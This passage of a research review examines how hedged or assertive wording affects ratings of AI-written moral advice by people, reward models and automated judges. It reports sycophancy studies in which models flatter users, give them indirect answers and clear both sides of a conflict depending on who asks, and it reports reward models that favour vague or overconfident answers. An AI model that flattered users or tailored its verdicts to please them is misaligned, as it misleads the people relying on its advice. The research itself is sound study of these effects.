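In the second study, a model found gaps in human comments and revised them. Raters ranked the revised comments highest on overall quality. This is closer to a controlled comparison, because each revision starts from the same advice as the original. The result suggests that good advice can be rated lower because of how it is presented, but filling gaps also adds content, so the gain could come from the new material rather than the wording. None of the raters' six questions was about how confident the advice sounded.

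### How much of a lead could hedging explain?

None of these studies isolates a tone effect, because the two answers in a pair differ in their arguments, vocabulary and often their verdicts as well as in their certainty. It's still possible to work out how much hedging could contribute to a model's lead. Let $p_M$ be the share of model answers that contain hedges, $p_H$ the share of human answers that do, and $h$ the change in an answer's rating when someone adds hedges to it. Hedging then changes the model's lead by

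$$(p_M - p_H) \times h$$

In a hypothetical study, 60% of the model's answers and 30% of the human answers are hedged, and hedging lowers an answer's rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Hedging then changes the model's average lead by $(0.6 - 0.3) \times (-0.2) = -0.06$ points. If the model led by 0.30 points, it would have led by 0.36 if no answers had been hedged.

If hedges add 0.2 points instead, they contribute 0.06 to the model's lead, which would have been 0.24 without them. An observed lead of 0.30 is compatible with both cases, so we can't tell whether raters liked the hedges from who won, even if we also know how often each side hedged.

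The hypothetical penalty of 0.2 points is plausible. Ratings in the first comparison by Meincke and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so 0.2 points would be about 0.14 standard deviations, slightly less than the effect of certainty in the replicated restaurant experiment. A contribution of 0.06 points in either direction would be too small to detect, because the uncertainty around the 0.11-point lead in that comparison spans three quarters of a point. The same contribution would change the result of a direct choice between two answers by roughly one percentage point.

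The formula also implies that if hedging changes an answer's rating by 0.2 points, it can explain at most 0.2 points of either side's lead, even when one side hedges every answer and the other hedges none. A much larger lead must come mostly from something else.

But the formula assumes that a hedge has the same effect wherever it appears, and the human experiments give good reasons to doubt that. "I guess" did far more damage than "I believe", and doubt about the facts did more harm than doubt about what they imply. Suppose that one author hedges in a harmless way and the other in a harmful way. Keeping the rates at 60% and 30%, the contributions are:

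| Effect of hedges on an answer's rating | Change in the model's lead |
|---|---|
| −0.2 for both authors | −0.06 |
| +0.2 for both authors | +0.06 |
| −0.2 for the human, none for the model | +0.06 |
| −0.2 for the model, none for the human | −0.12 |

In the third row, hedging helps the model relative to the human, although no reader likes hedges and the model hedges twice as often. The model's hedges don't lower its ratings, while the human's lower his by 0.2 points in three answers out of ten. A researcher who saw only that the side with more hedges had gained from hedging would wrongly conclude that readers like hedges.

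The sum also treats an answer as either hedged or not, so one "perhaps" before a doubtful fact counts the same as a "perhaps" in every sentence. It leaves out what the reader already believes, which could strengthen the effect for some people and reverse it for others. It also leaves out whatever tends to accompany hedges. Writers who aren't sure often give the reason, so hedged answers may contain more caveats. If readers value the caveats and dislike the hedges, an analyst who looks only at hedges could find no effect.

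### What the published texts could still show

The materials and data from three of these studies are on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. Anyone could use them to check whether the model's lead was larger on the dilemmas where it hedged more than the human did. Coders who weren't told whether a model or a person wrote each answer would mark its hedges, boosters and caveats, and record its verdict, if any. A separate group of readers could rate how assertive each answer sounds, since word counts are a poor measure of assertiveness in moral prose.

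For this purpose, the number of texts matters more than the number of raters, because each pair of texts supplies only one difference in hedging, however many people rate it. The last column of the table below gives the smallest correlation between that difference and the model's lead that a reanalysis would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Study | Pairs of texts | People who compared each pair | Detectable correlation |
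|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | 10 | 286 | 0.79 |
| Meincke and colleagues, later blind choices | 20 | about 53 | 0.59 |
| Howe and colleagues, each survey | 50 | about 8 | 0.39 |

The first two studies could reveal only a very strong relationship. The advice-column surveys look more promising, but eight people judged each pair, so the percentage who preferred ChatGPT's answer is a rough estimate for any single dilemma, and that noise weakens any correlation. Together, the two surveys contain 100 ChatGPT answers but still only 50 from columnists.

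In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) did this kind of analysis for other features of wording. They collected justifications from people and two GPT-3.5 models for decisions in 60 scenarios. Participants then guessed whether a person or a model had written each justification and said whether they agreed with it. Length, typos and first-person words strongly affected the guesses but had no consistent relationship with agreement.

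Words such as "lives" and "save" did predict disagreement. But these words tend to appear in arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue several, a conclusion that many participants rejected, so participants may have objected to the conclusion rather than the words. An analysis of hedges could go wrong in the same way. If advisers write "perhaps" mostly when they recommend something unpopular, hedged answers will get low ratings even if nobody minds the hedge. The coders' record of verdicts would help, but with only 20 or 50 pairs it would be hard to adjust for verdict, length and caveats at once.

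Garcia and colleagues also found that participants agreed less with justifications they believed a model had written, whoever the real author was. First-person wording made a text seem human, so "I think you should tell her" might gain agreement because it seems to come from a person rather than because it sounds modest. This possibility matters most when raters know that some of the texts come from a machine. Aharoni and colleagues and Howe and colleagues collected their quality ratings before they mentioned a machine to participants.

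Editing the published texts would be more informative than counting their words. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite one model's justifications to be shorter and include typos, which made the author harder to identify. In the most emotionally difficult scenarios, participants showed no clear preference between the rewritten texts and the human ones, but their preference for the model's original texts hadn't been statistically clear either. Such rewriting can also change the content, so the word-by-word swaps that Park and colleagues used on explanations of pictures are safer.

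A researcher could show some readers each pair of answers, one from a model and one from a person, as published, and show other readers the same pair edited so that both answers express the same level of certainty. The model's lead in the first group minus its lead in the second would measure how much hedging contributed, without assuming that a hedge lowers the model's and the person's ratings equally.

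## How often models hedge on moral questions, and what raters reward

Studies of how often models and people hedge seem to conflict, in large part because they define hedging differently. One found more boosters than hedges in models' moral explanations, while another found that models answer personal questions indirectly four times as often as people do. The blind comparisons did not measure how often models or people hedged.

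### Boosters and hedges in moral explanations

Besides their experiment with readers, Park and colleagues measured how often six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used boosters (such as "definitely") and hedges (such as "might") in explanations of moral scenarios. They collected 50 explanations from each model for each of three prompts, and used GPT-5.2 to record which ones contained boosters or hedges. Depending on the model, boosters appeared in roughly 35–50% of explanations and hedges in 24–48%. Boosters were more common, though the gap varied between models.

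By this count, models don't hedge habitually. But two of the three prompts asked the model to state how certain it was, which probably raised both figures. Park and colleagues based their prompts on those in *Relying on the Unreliable*, which tested nine models from 2023 on factual multiple-choice questions. Asking models how certain they were made a very large difference in that study.

| Prompt | Any marker of certainty | Boosters | Hedges |
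|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Explain step by step | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| State your certainty | 71% | 24% | 15% |
| Explain and state certainty | 57% | 24% | 20% |

(The first column of figures is larger than the other two combined because it includes phrases that fall between a booster and a hedge.)

If the newer models react similarly to these prompts, most of the markers in the moral explanations came from the two prompts that asked for them. People rarely ask for such markers when they ask a chatbot for advice. An explanation also counts as hedged in these figures if it contains even one hedge, and the scenarios came with pictures, so some hedges may have been about what the pictures showed.

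### Uncertainty that the wording does not show

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured moral uncertainty in 32 open models without looking at wording at all. Each model read about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it would hit. The researchers began the model's answer with the word "Case", so that the next word would almost always be "1" or "2", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each. Their measure of confidence is the squared gap between the two:

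$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

A model that assigns the two options probabilities of 80% and 20% has a confidence of 0.36, while one that assigns 51% and 49% has a confidence of 0.0004. Both could answer "Case 1" without hedging, so we can't tell from this study how often models hedge.

The study does show that confidence on these dilemmas depended more on the model than on the moral issue. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident, and Meta's Llama models tended not to be, whether the scenario was about the victims' ages or the number of lives. In the survey the researchers used for comparison, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less decided about whether the car should intervene or stay on course, while most models were about equally confident on both issues.

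Kwon and colleagues also made the models less predictable by randomly disabling parts of the mechanism that relates the words of a text to each other. At the higher of the two rates they tried, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. The researchers suggest that lowering a model's confidence can bring its moral choices closer to people's. In their own breakdown, however, the models' average uncertainty about each scenario hardly changed, while their choices depended more on the scenario. The models may have improved by responding more to the details, without becoming less certain about any particular case.

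A model with sensible internal probabilities would still need to express them in the right words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of predicted probabilities and had them choose a phrase from a list that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but they did not reliably choose a stronger phrase for a higher probability, even when given the key statistics directly. The predictions were about things like floods, cancer and restaurants, where the correct probability was known, whereas it is never known for a moral verdict.

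### Indirect answers to personal questions

The best evidence that models hedge a lot comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) count indirect answers as sycophantic because a vague answer spares users from hearing something unwelcome. They asked 11 models 3,027 personal advice questions and compared the answers with ones written by people. The questions came from earlier studies, including Howe and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with advice columnists.

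GPT-4o classified each answer as direct or indirect, and matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The models gave indirect answers 84% of the time on average, compared with 21% for people. The study also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's consensus was that the poster was at fault. The first column below shows each model's rate, calculated by adding its published difference from the human rate to the human rate, and the second shows that difference in percentage points.

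| Writer | Indirect answers to advice questions | Difference from people on the Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | – |
| GPT-5 | 53% | +25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | +28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | +57 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | +87 |
| Average of 11 models | 84% | +57 |

Even models from one company differ greatly in how often they hedge, so general statements about how models hedge can mislead. GPT-5 was indirect about half as often as GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and September 2025. Park and colleagues' newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from 2026, but they measured something else, so we can't tell from the two studies whether models have become more direct since.

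"Indirect" is also a much broader category than "hedged". *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, defined it as hedging, expressing uncertainty, or offering suggestions rather than commands. In one example, someone with depression and social anxiety asked how to be more positive. A person told them to start and end every day by listing things they were grateful for, while GPT-4o offered "some strategies that might help". GPT-4o expressed little doubt, but it left the user to choose. The phrase "might help" appeared in 18% of the models' answers and 37% of GPT-4o's.

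In the affair example, "you might start by asking how things are at home" would probably count as indirect, although it gives the woman a first step and expresses no doubt about taking it. The hedged answer ("perhaps you should tell her") and the withheld verdict would presumably count as indirect too. The caveated answer probably would not, because it states plainly what to do and when not to do it.

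These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for how much hedging contributes to a model's lead. Suppose every indirect answer counts as hedged and hedging lowers an answer's rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Hedging then lowers the average model's rating by $(0.84 - 0.21) \times 0.2 \approx 0.13$ points relative to human advisers, and GPT-5's by about 0.06. Both are upper estimates if, as seems likely, readers mind a list of suggestions less than they mind an adviser who sounds unsure.

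### Indirect answers that still have a verdict

A model can write very indirectly and still take a side. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a parent asks whether it was wrong to tell a daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." GPT-4o replied that the situation was complex and that no one could tell the parent exactly how to feel. When the researchers limited it to a one-word verdict, it answered that the parent was not at fault. Gemini told the parent, "Yes, you are wrong."

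This example is one of 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides. The original poster, whom the forum had cleared, wrote one version, and GPT-4o wrote the other from the point of view of the person in the wrong. Models cleared both sides in 48% of conflicts on average when they could give only a verdict, and were indirect with both sides in 41% when they could write freely.

The two figures can differ widely for a single model. DeepSeek-V3 told both sides they were not in the wrong in 65% of conflicts but was indirect with both in only 16%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 40% and 60%. DeepSeek-V3 takes positions readily, but they often depend on who is asking.

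It is harder to establish how often models withhold a verdict altogether. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's human annotators found that models did so 15–19% of the time, far below the 84% of answers that were indirect in *ELEPHANT*, though the models and questions differ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, models were also rarely indecisive. Together, these results suggest that models are more inclined to soften a verdict than to leave it out.

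The softening is also easy to remove. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be less indirect where appropriate, its rate of indirect answers to the advice questions fell from 78 points above people's to 14 points below, or from 99% to about 7% by the same arithmetic as in the table. A developer or user can therefore change the amount of hedging with one sentence, and a study of "GPT-4o's advice" describes the model only under the instructions it was given. The instruction didn't make the model good at judging when to be less indirect, however. The researchers found that such instructions tended to change either nearly all answers or nearly none.

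### What preference labels reward

If raters dislike hedges, training on their preferences should remove hedges from models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this by comparing models at different stages of training and by examining the preference labels.

The first test compared three related OpenAI models. One had been trained only to predict text, the second had also been trained on examples of good answers, and the third had been trained on human preferences as well. When answering factual questions, the first two used more hedges than boosters, while the third used more boosters. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat version had been trained on both examples and preferences. Only the OpenAI results therefore suggest that preference training was responsible, and those models may have differed in other ways.

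For the second test, the researchers searched four preference datasets for boosters and hedges in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected. Cheng and colleagues later made a similar comparison for their own category of indirect answers, using 1,445 advice questions from three datasets and 10,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

| Labels | What the researchers counted | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
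|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets | Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Four datasets | Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Advice questions | Indirect answers | 58% | 54% |
| Helpful and Harmless | Indirect answers | 47% | 41% |

The first study found a bias against hedges, and raters also slightly preferred plain text to text with boosters. This agrees with Rathi and colleagues' finding that people rely on unmarked statements at least as much as on emphatic ones. Removing the "perhaps" from the advice about the affair should therefore improve its scores more than adding a "clearly" would.

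Raters were slightly biased against hedging. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. That means hedged texts won about 46 to 48 of every 100 comparisons, depending on whether the 9% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. An open reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more heavily than the raters did.

Cheng and colleagues' gaps go the other way and look larger, but they are modest too. Let $d$ be the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is indirect, and $w$ the share of those pairs that the indirect answer wins. The gap between chosen and rejected answers is then

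$$d\,(2w - 1)$$

If $d$ is 30% (an invented figure), a 4-point gap means that the indirect answer wins about 57% of the time. The gap for the advice questions is also only just statistically significant. The 6-point gap in the larger dataset is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Helpful and Harmless was one of the four datasets in the earlier study, so people could cite the same labels as evidence that raters penalize uncertainty and that they reward it. The earlier study pooled its datasets, and the other three could have produced the penalty for hedges, which may explain part of the disagreement. The difference in definitions probably explains more. A search for phrases such as "I'm not sure" finds them in about 5% of texts, while GPT-4o classified over 40% of the same kind of text as indirect. Most indirect answers therefore contain none of the phrases that the first team counted. Raters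 may well dislike "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" as an answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania and like "here are some things you could try" as an answer to one about loneliness.

Neither result shows that tone itself affects ratings. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged answers to factual questions may lose because they are worse answers. Indirect answers may win because they are kinder. In the advice questions, 38% of chosen answers also validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones. For the Helpful and Harmless labels, raters were supposed to reward harmlessness as well as help, and an answer that avoids firm instructions may seem safer.

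In Cheng and colleagues' attempts to reduce sycophancy, training a model to validate users less apparently also made it more direct. They first trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer was direct whenever a person had answered directly. Its rate of indirect answers fell from 73 points above people's to 4 points below. When they chose the pairs to reduce validation instead, without regard to directness, the rate still fell to 36 points above people's. Ordinary training could easily have the opposite effect, making models vaguer if raters reward warmth.

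That experiment also shows what consistent labels can do, but the labels in the table are far from consistent and come from questions of all kinds. If raters penalize hedges on facts and reward gentle suggestions in advice, a model trained on both could learn to state facts plainly and give advice gently, or it could apply the habit it learned from one to the other. Moral advice contains both hedges on facts, such as "your colleague may be mistaken," and suggestions, such as "you could ask her first."

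### Definitive moral judgments in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had asked the questions themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't reflect their values.

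No one could read that many private conversations, so models sorted them. A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk to moral judgment was moderate if the user regularly treated the model as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

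The model then summarized the flagged conversations, and software grouped similar summaries. This is how the researchers found conversations in which Claude acted as what they call a moral arbiter. Claude described people in the user's life as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first asking what the user valued.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations involved severe cases of users handing over moral judgment. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The scale measures how far users hand over their judgment, whether the answers sound certain or hedged, so these figures don't show how often models sound certain on moral questions. A woman who asks once whether to tell her friend about the affair might count as mild or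 none, even if the answer begins with "clearly".

The ratings came from a different set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for all three kinds of risk. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of firmness from that of anything else in those conversations, so it can't establish that users like being told firmly who is right, though they may.

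The most obvious alternative explanation is that users like being agreed with. Suppose the woman has already told her friend, the friend is furious, and she asks a model whether she was wrong. "You clearly did the right thing, and she is being unfair" is both assertive and flattering, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which quality she liked. Assertiveness and flattery often occurred together in the conversations that distorted users' beliefs, where the most common problem was flattering agreement, sometimes in words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Separating their effects would require ratings of an equally assertive answer that blamed her ("clearly, you should have stayed out of it") and of a hedged answer that took her side.

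Ratings also depend on which users choose to leave them. In the invented example below, users are equally satisfied with both kinds of answer, but satisfied users are twice as likely to leave a rating when the answer is definitive, perhaps because they feel relieved.

| Answer | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
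| Definitive | 600 | 400 | 24 (4% rate) | 8 (2% rate) | 75% |
| Hedged | 600 | 400 | 12 (2% rate) | 8 (2% rate) | 60% |

The definitive answers look 15 points better, although the same number of people liked each kind. Sharma and colleagues warn of a similar problem with another of their results. The share of risky conversations in the rated data seemed to rise over the year, and a change in who leaves ratings could be part of the reason.

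Users also differ, and those who hand over many decisions to a model may already trust it and tend to rate everything it writes highly. An experiment could address this by randomly assigning users a hedged or an assertive version of the same verdict and asking all of them to rate it.

The ratings also come too early to capture regret. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had written for them and later expressed regret, in phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would still count in Claude's favor.

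### What developers say they want

According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central to training, but developers now often add artificial training data that they generate from documents about how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document a model specification, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A written rule against evasive or overconfident answers could in principle counteract a bias in raters' labels.

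Such a rule has to define which answers are evasive, and the two scales in this section differ on this. Sharma and colleagues' scale rates a conversation as posing no risk to the user's moral judgment when the model helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing one. Cheng and colleagues would probably classify many of those answers as indirect, and they warn that indirectness can be harmful when a situation calls for firmer advice. The answer that withheld a verdict on the affair ("only you can decide what is right here") would therefore do well on Sharma and colleagues' scale but badly on Cheng and colleagues'.

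The disagreement is partly about what users need. Sharma and colleagues worry about users who let a model decide what matters to them. Cheng and colleagues are more concerned about users who have behaved badly and are never told so, but they describe the ideal behavior for a model as an open question and note that politeness in some cultures calls for indirectness.

The caveated answer might satisfy both, because it gives a firm verdict and an exception that the woman can check for herself. The preference data are least informative about this kind of answer, because neither team counted caveats separately.

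## Automated judges and written scoring rubrics

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers have models do much of it. These models don't respond to tone exactly as people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that one reward model penalized hedges much more heavily than the raters whose labels it was trained on. Others give high scores to vague answers that people reject. A written rubric can limit these differences by stating in advance what a good answer contains, but rubric writers disagree about how much a firm verdict should count.

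### How a model produces a score

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure, developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference labels so that the chosen answer in each pair gets the higher number. If $R_c$ and $R_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the model's predicted probability that a rater would choose the first is

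$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_c - R_r)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

This procedure doesn't give the reward model raters' reasons for choosing an answer. If answers containing "I'm not sure" usually lose because their writers knew less, the model can improve its predictions by penalizing the phrase itself. It will then penalize the phrase in good answers too.

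A slight human preference can also become an absolute one. If raters choose a plain answer over an otherwise identical hedged one 54% of the time, a reward model that learns this perfectly will score the plain answer $\ln(0.54/0.46) \approx 0.16$ points higher. This gap accurately reflects the raters' choices, but a developer who uses the scores to pick the better answer will pick the plain one every time, and a model trained on the scores will get a slightly higher reward for each hedge it drops.

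An automated judge usually reads an instruction, the question and one or two answers, then writes its verdict. How an answer's tone affects the verdict depends on what the judge learned in training and how the instruction is worded.

### Hedges on answers of known correctness

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the most direct test of automated judges. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. They had GPT-4o add a booster ("I am confident") or a hedge ("I'm not sure") without changing the meaning, and people checked the edits. The researchers also gave the judges a reference answer for each question, so the judges only had to check whether the answer matched it.

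The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's 844 correct answers.

| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The smaller Llama model rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. Only GPT-4-turbo became more lenient, and the change was slight. The effect was smaller for the Bing answers, where GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

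Because the set also included incorrect answers, sensitivity and threshold can be calculated separately, which Park and colleagues' totals didn't allow for human readers. With hedges, GPT-4o caught slightly more of GPT-4's incorrect answers (88.6%, up from 82.1%), but it also judged more correct answers to be wrong (26.3%, up from 7.3%). Sensitivity ($d'$) fell from 2.37 to 1.84, meaning GPT-4o became worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. Its threshold ($c$) fell from 0.27 to −0.29, meaning it also became readier to call an answer wrong.

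Some of the rejections are defensible, though. The hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know", which come close to withholding the answer, and "seems unlikely", which can reverse a claim. These three phrases made up about 21% of the hedges, so they could in principle explain all of GPT-4o's 19-point drop, but less than half of the smaller Llama's 47-point drop.

Nine people did the same task on 100 of the answers, with three people for each wording. They were right 87.3% of the time for both plain answers and answers with boosters, and 87.0% of the time for hedged ones. People evidently ignore tone when they can see the correct answer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no reference answer, reported more errors in cautious text. Raters of moral advice can't be given a reference answer, so they may react more like the crowdworkers.

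The researchers also gave the judges 823 pairs of answers to simple instructions, with one correct answer in each pair. When both answers were plain, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. This fell to 90.9% when only the correct answer had a booster and 88.3% when only the correct answer had a hedge. For the smaller Llama, the figures were 77.0%, 67.4% and 46.8%. GPT-4-turbo had been lenient toward hedges when it graded single answers, but it penalized them in this test, and its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%.

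Hedges affected automated judges' choices most when neither answer had to be wrong. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger OpenAI model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, a drop of about 36 points. When exactly one answer was correct, the same judge's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. This is probably because tone matters more when the content doesn't settle the choice. Moral advice is often like this, because two conflicting answers can both be defensible.

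These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedges and boosters, so current judges may well be less affected by them. Warning the judges that such wording could mislead them, or having them reason before deciding, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. All the tasks had checkable answers, so the percentages can't be applied directly to moral advice.

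### Rewards for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested reward models with numbers instead of phrases. They instructed the model being graded to state its confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence score to each answer. In some comparisons, the two answers were identical except that one ended with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when raters had rejected the answer.

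Training on preferences could make models overconfident. In the two model families studied, versions trained this way mostly stated high confidence when answering common-sense questions, while earlier versions gave a wider range of confidence scores.

One of their remedies adjusts the reward during training. It first scores the answer without its confidence statement ($\hat{r}$), and then compares that score with a running average of recent ones ($\bar{r}$). With confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

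$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.4 gets an adjusted reward of 1.72 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.08 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.6 gets 0.28 if it states 0.9, and 0.92 if it states 0.1. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

The second remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of math problems, this reduced the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly.

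Neither method requires knowing the correct answers, because both treat a high reward or a rater's choice as the sign of a good answer. That is reasonable in math, where raters can often recognize a correct solution. On moral questions, the same training would teach a model to sound sure when raters liked its verdict and unsure when they didn't. Landes and colleagues found that people rated altruistic advice far higher than selfish advice, so a model trained this way might express doubt mainly about unwelcome conclusions.

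### Vague answers without hedges

Reward models that penalize admissions of doubt don't necessarily reward clear commitments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared precise and vague answers to questions about language technology research. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a question and explained none of them. GPT-4o wrote both versions, with instructions to keep them about the same length.

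Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time on average, much more often than people preferred it. Their scores went against the human majority in more than half of the comparisons, which is worse than chance. Three automated judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also chose vague answers more often than people did.

The people in this test were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They knew what they were testing for, and they had picked a subject in which a vague answer is clearly bad. It's less clear how people would rate a broad answer to a moral question, where breadth can be a virtue. Howe and colleagues' participants chose ChatGPT's advice over a columnist's as "more balanced".

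The findings on hedges and vagueness are compatible, because vague answers often contain no hedges. The answer that withholds a verdict on the affair, for example, never uses "perhaps". Suppose a reward model has learned to subtract 0.5 when an answer expresses self-doubt and to add 0.2 for each consideration it mentions. The answer "I'm not sure, but I'd tell her, because she is making plans on a false belief" scores −0.3. An answer that mentions honesty, loyalty, privacy and the couple's children, but recommends nothing, scores +0.8.

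Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favor vagueness because vague statements are hard to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less. Most moral claims are hard to prove wrong even when they are precise, so raters have even less reason to prefer the precise answer.

The bias is at least partly fixable. The researchers retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer was long, full of jargon or vague. The preference for vague answers fell from 61% to 38.5%, and performance on a general test of reward models dropped by only about 0.9%.

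### Three rubrics

A rubric's designers decide in advance whether a firm verdict earns points. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) scores ethical reasoning from 0 to 100 on analytic quality, breadth of considerations, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. It defines decisiveness as the ability to reach a well-justified decision "quickly, clearly and directly", even when considerations compete. To score well on every criterion, an answer therefore has to cover many considerations and still commit to one option.

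The researchers expected breadth and decisiveness to conflict, but when GPT-4o rated seven models, including itself, on six new dilemmas, the two scores correlated at about 0.95 across the models. Good models may be good at both, or GPT-4o's five scores for each model may all reflect one overall impression. GPT-4o's explanation lists occasional hesitancy as a reason Gemini 2 lost points, but decisiveness was the highest of Gemini 2's five scores.

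In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) give credit for recognizing when needed information is missing, rather than for deciding quickly. They argue that a moral adviser must do this. A model that gives a verdict however little it knows could do well on ordinary tests, they say, but would fail with real problems.

Raters used five questions to compare answers from models and people. One asked which answer better combined its reasons into "clear, overall moral conclusions", and another asked which better identified additional information that might matter. In the first experiment, with 590 raters and scenarios from earlier research, Llama 3.3's answers did significantly better than the human answers on both. Its estimated advantage on each was 0.20 on a log-odds scale, which means raters would prefer its answer to a human one about 55% of the time. An answer can therefore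 reach a clear conclusion and also list missing facts.

The researchers asked every model and person for a judgment and for missing information in turn, so anyone could point out missing information and still give a verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show how raters would treat an adviser who asked a question instead of answering. The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones. No model differed significantly from people in the clarity of its conclusions, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash was notably better than people at identifying missing information.

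Few other tests measure whether a model knows when it needs more information. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on moral competence in language models, and only three test this. All but one of the papers ask models for verdicts, and about three-quarters compare the model's judgment with a reference answer. Tests that use a reference answer usually give no credit for a response like "it depends on what she has told you."

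*MoReBench* (2025) has a separate checklist for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each checklist. About 39% of the criteria cover identifying relevant considerations, 24% cover how those considerations interact, and 16% cover helping the person act. The rest cover clear reasoning and avoiding harm. None of these categories covers how certain the text sounds.

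*MoReBench* allows hedging but penalizes detachment. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32% of the criteria for helpful outcomes, while GPT-5 satisfied 68%. The researchers found that, in the reasoning they read, the Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. These scores are for the models' reasoning (or summaries of it), which users may never see. Claude could have planned "a balanced analysis" there and still given firmer advice in its answer.

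### The four answers under two rubrics

The sample answers about the affair show how much the choice of rubric affects the scores. The first table uses Neuman and colleagues' definitions but omits consistency, which requires asking the same question repeatedly. The ratings are illustrative. The assertive and hedged answers differ only in tone, so only their decisiveness scores differ. The last column combines the four scores using the researchers' method, the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the scores' product).

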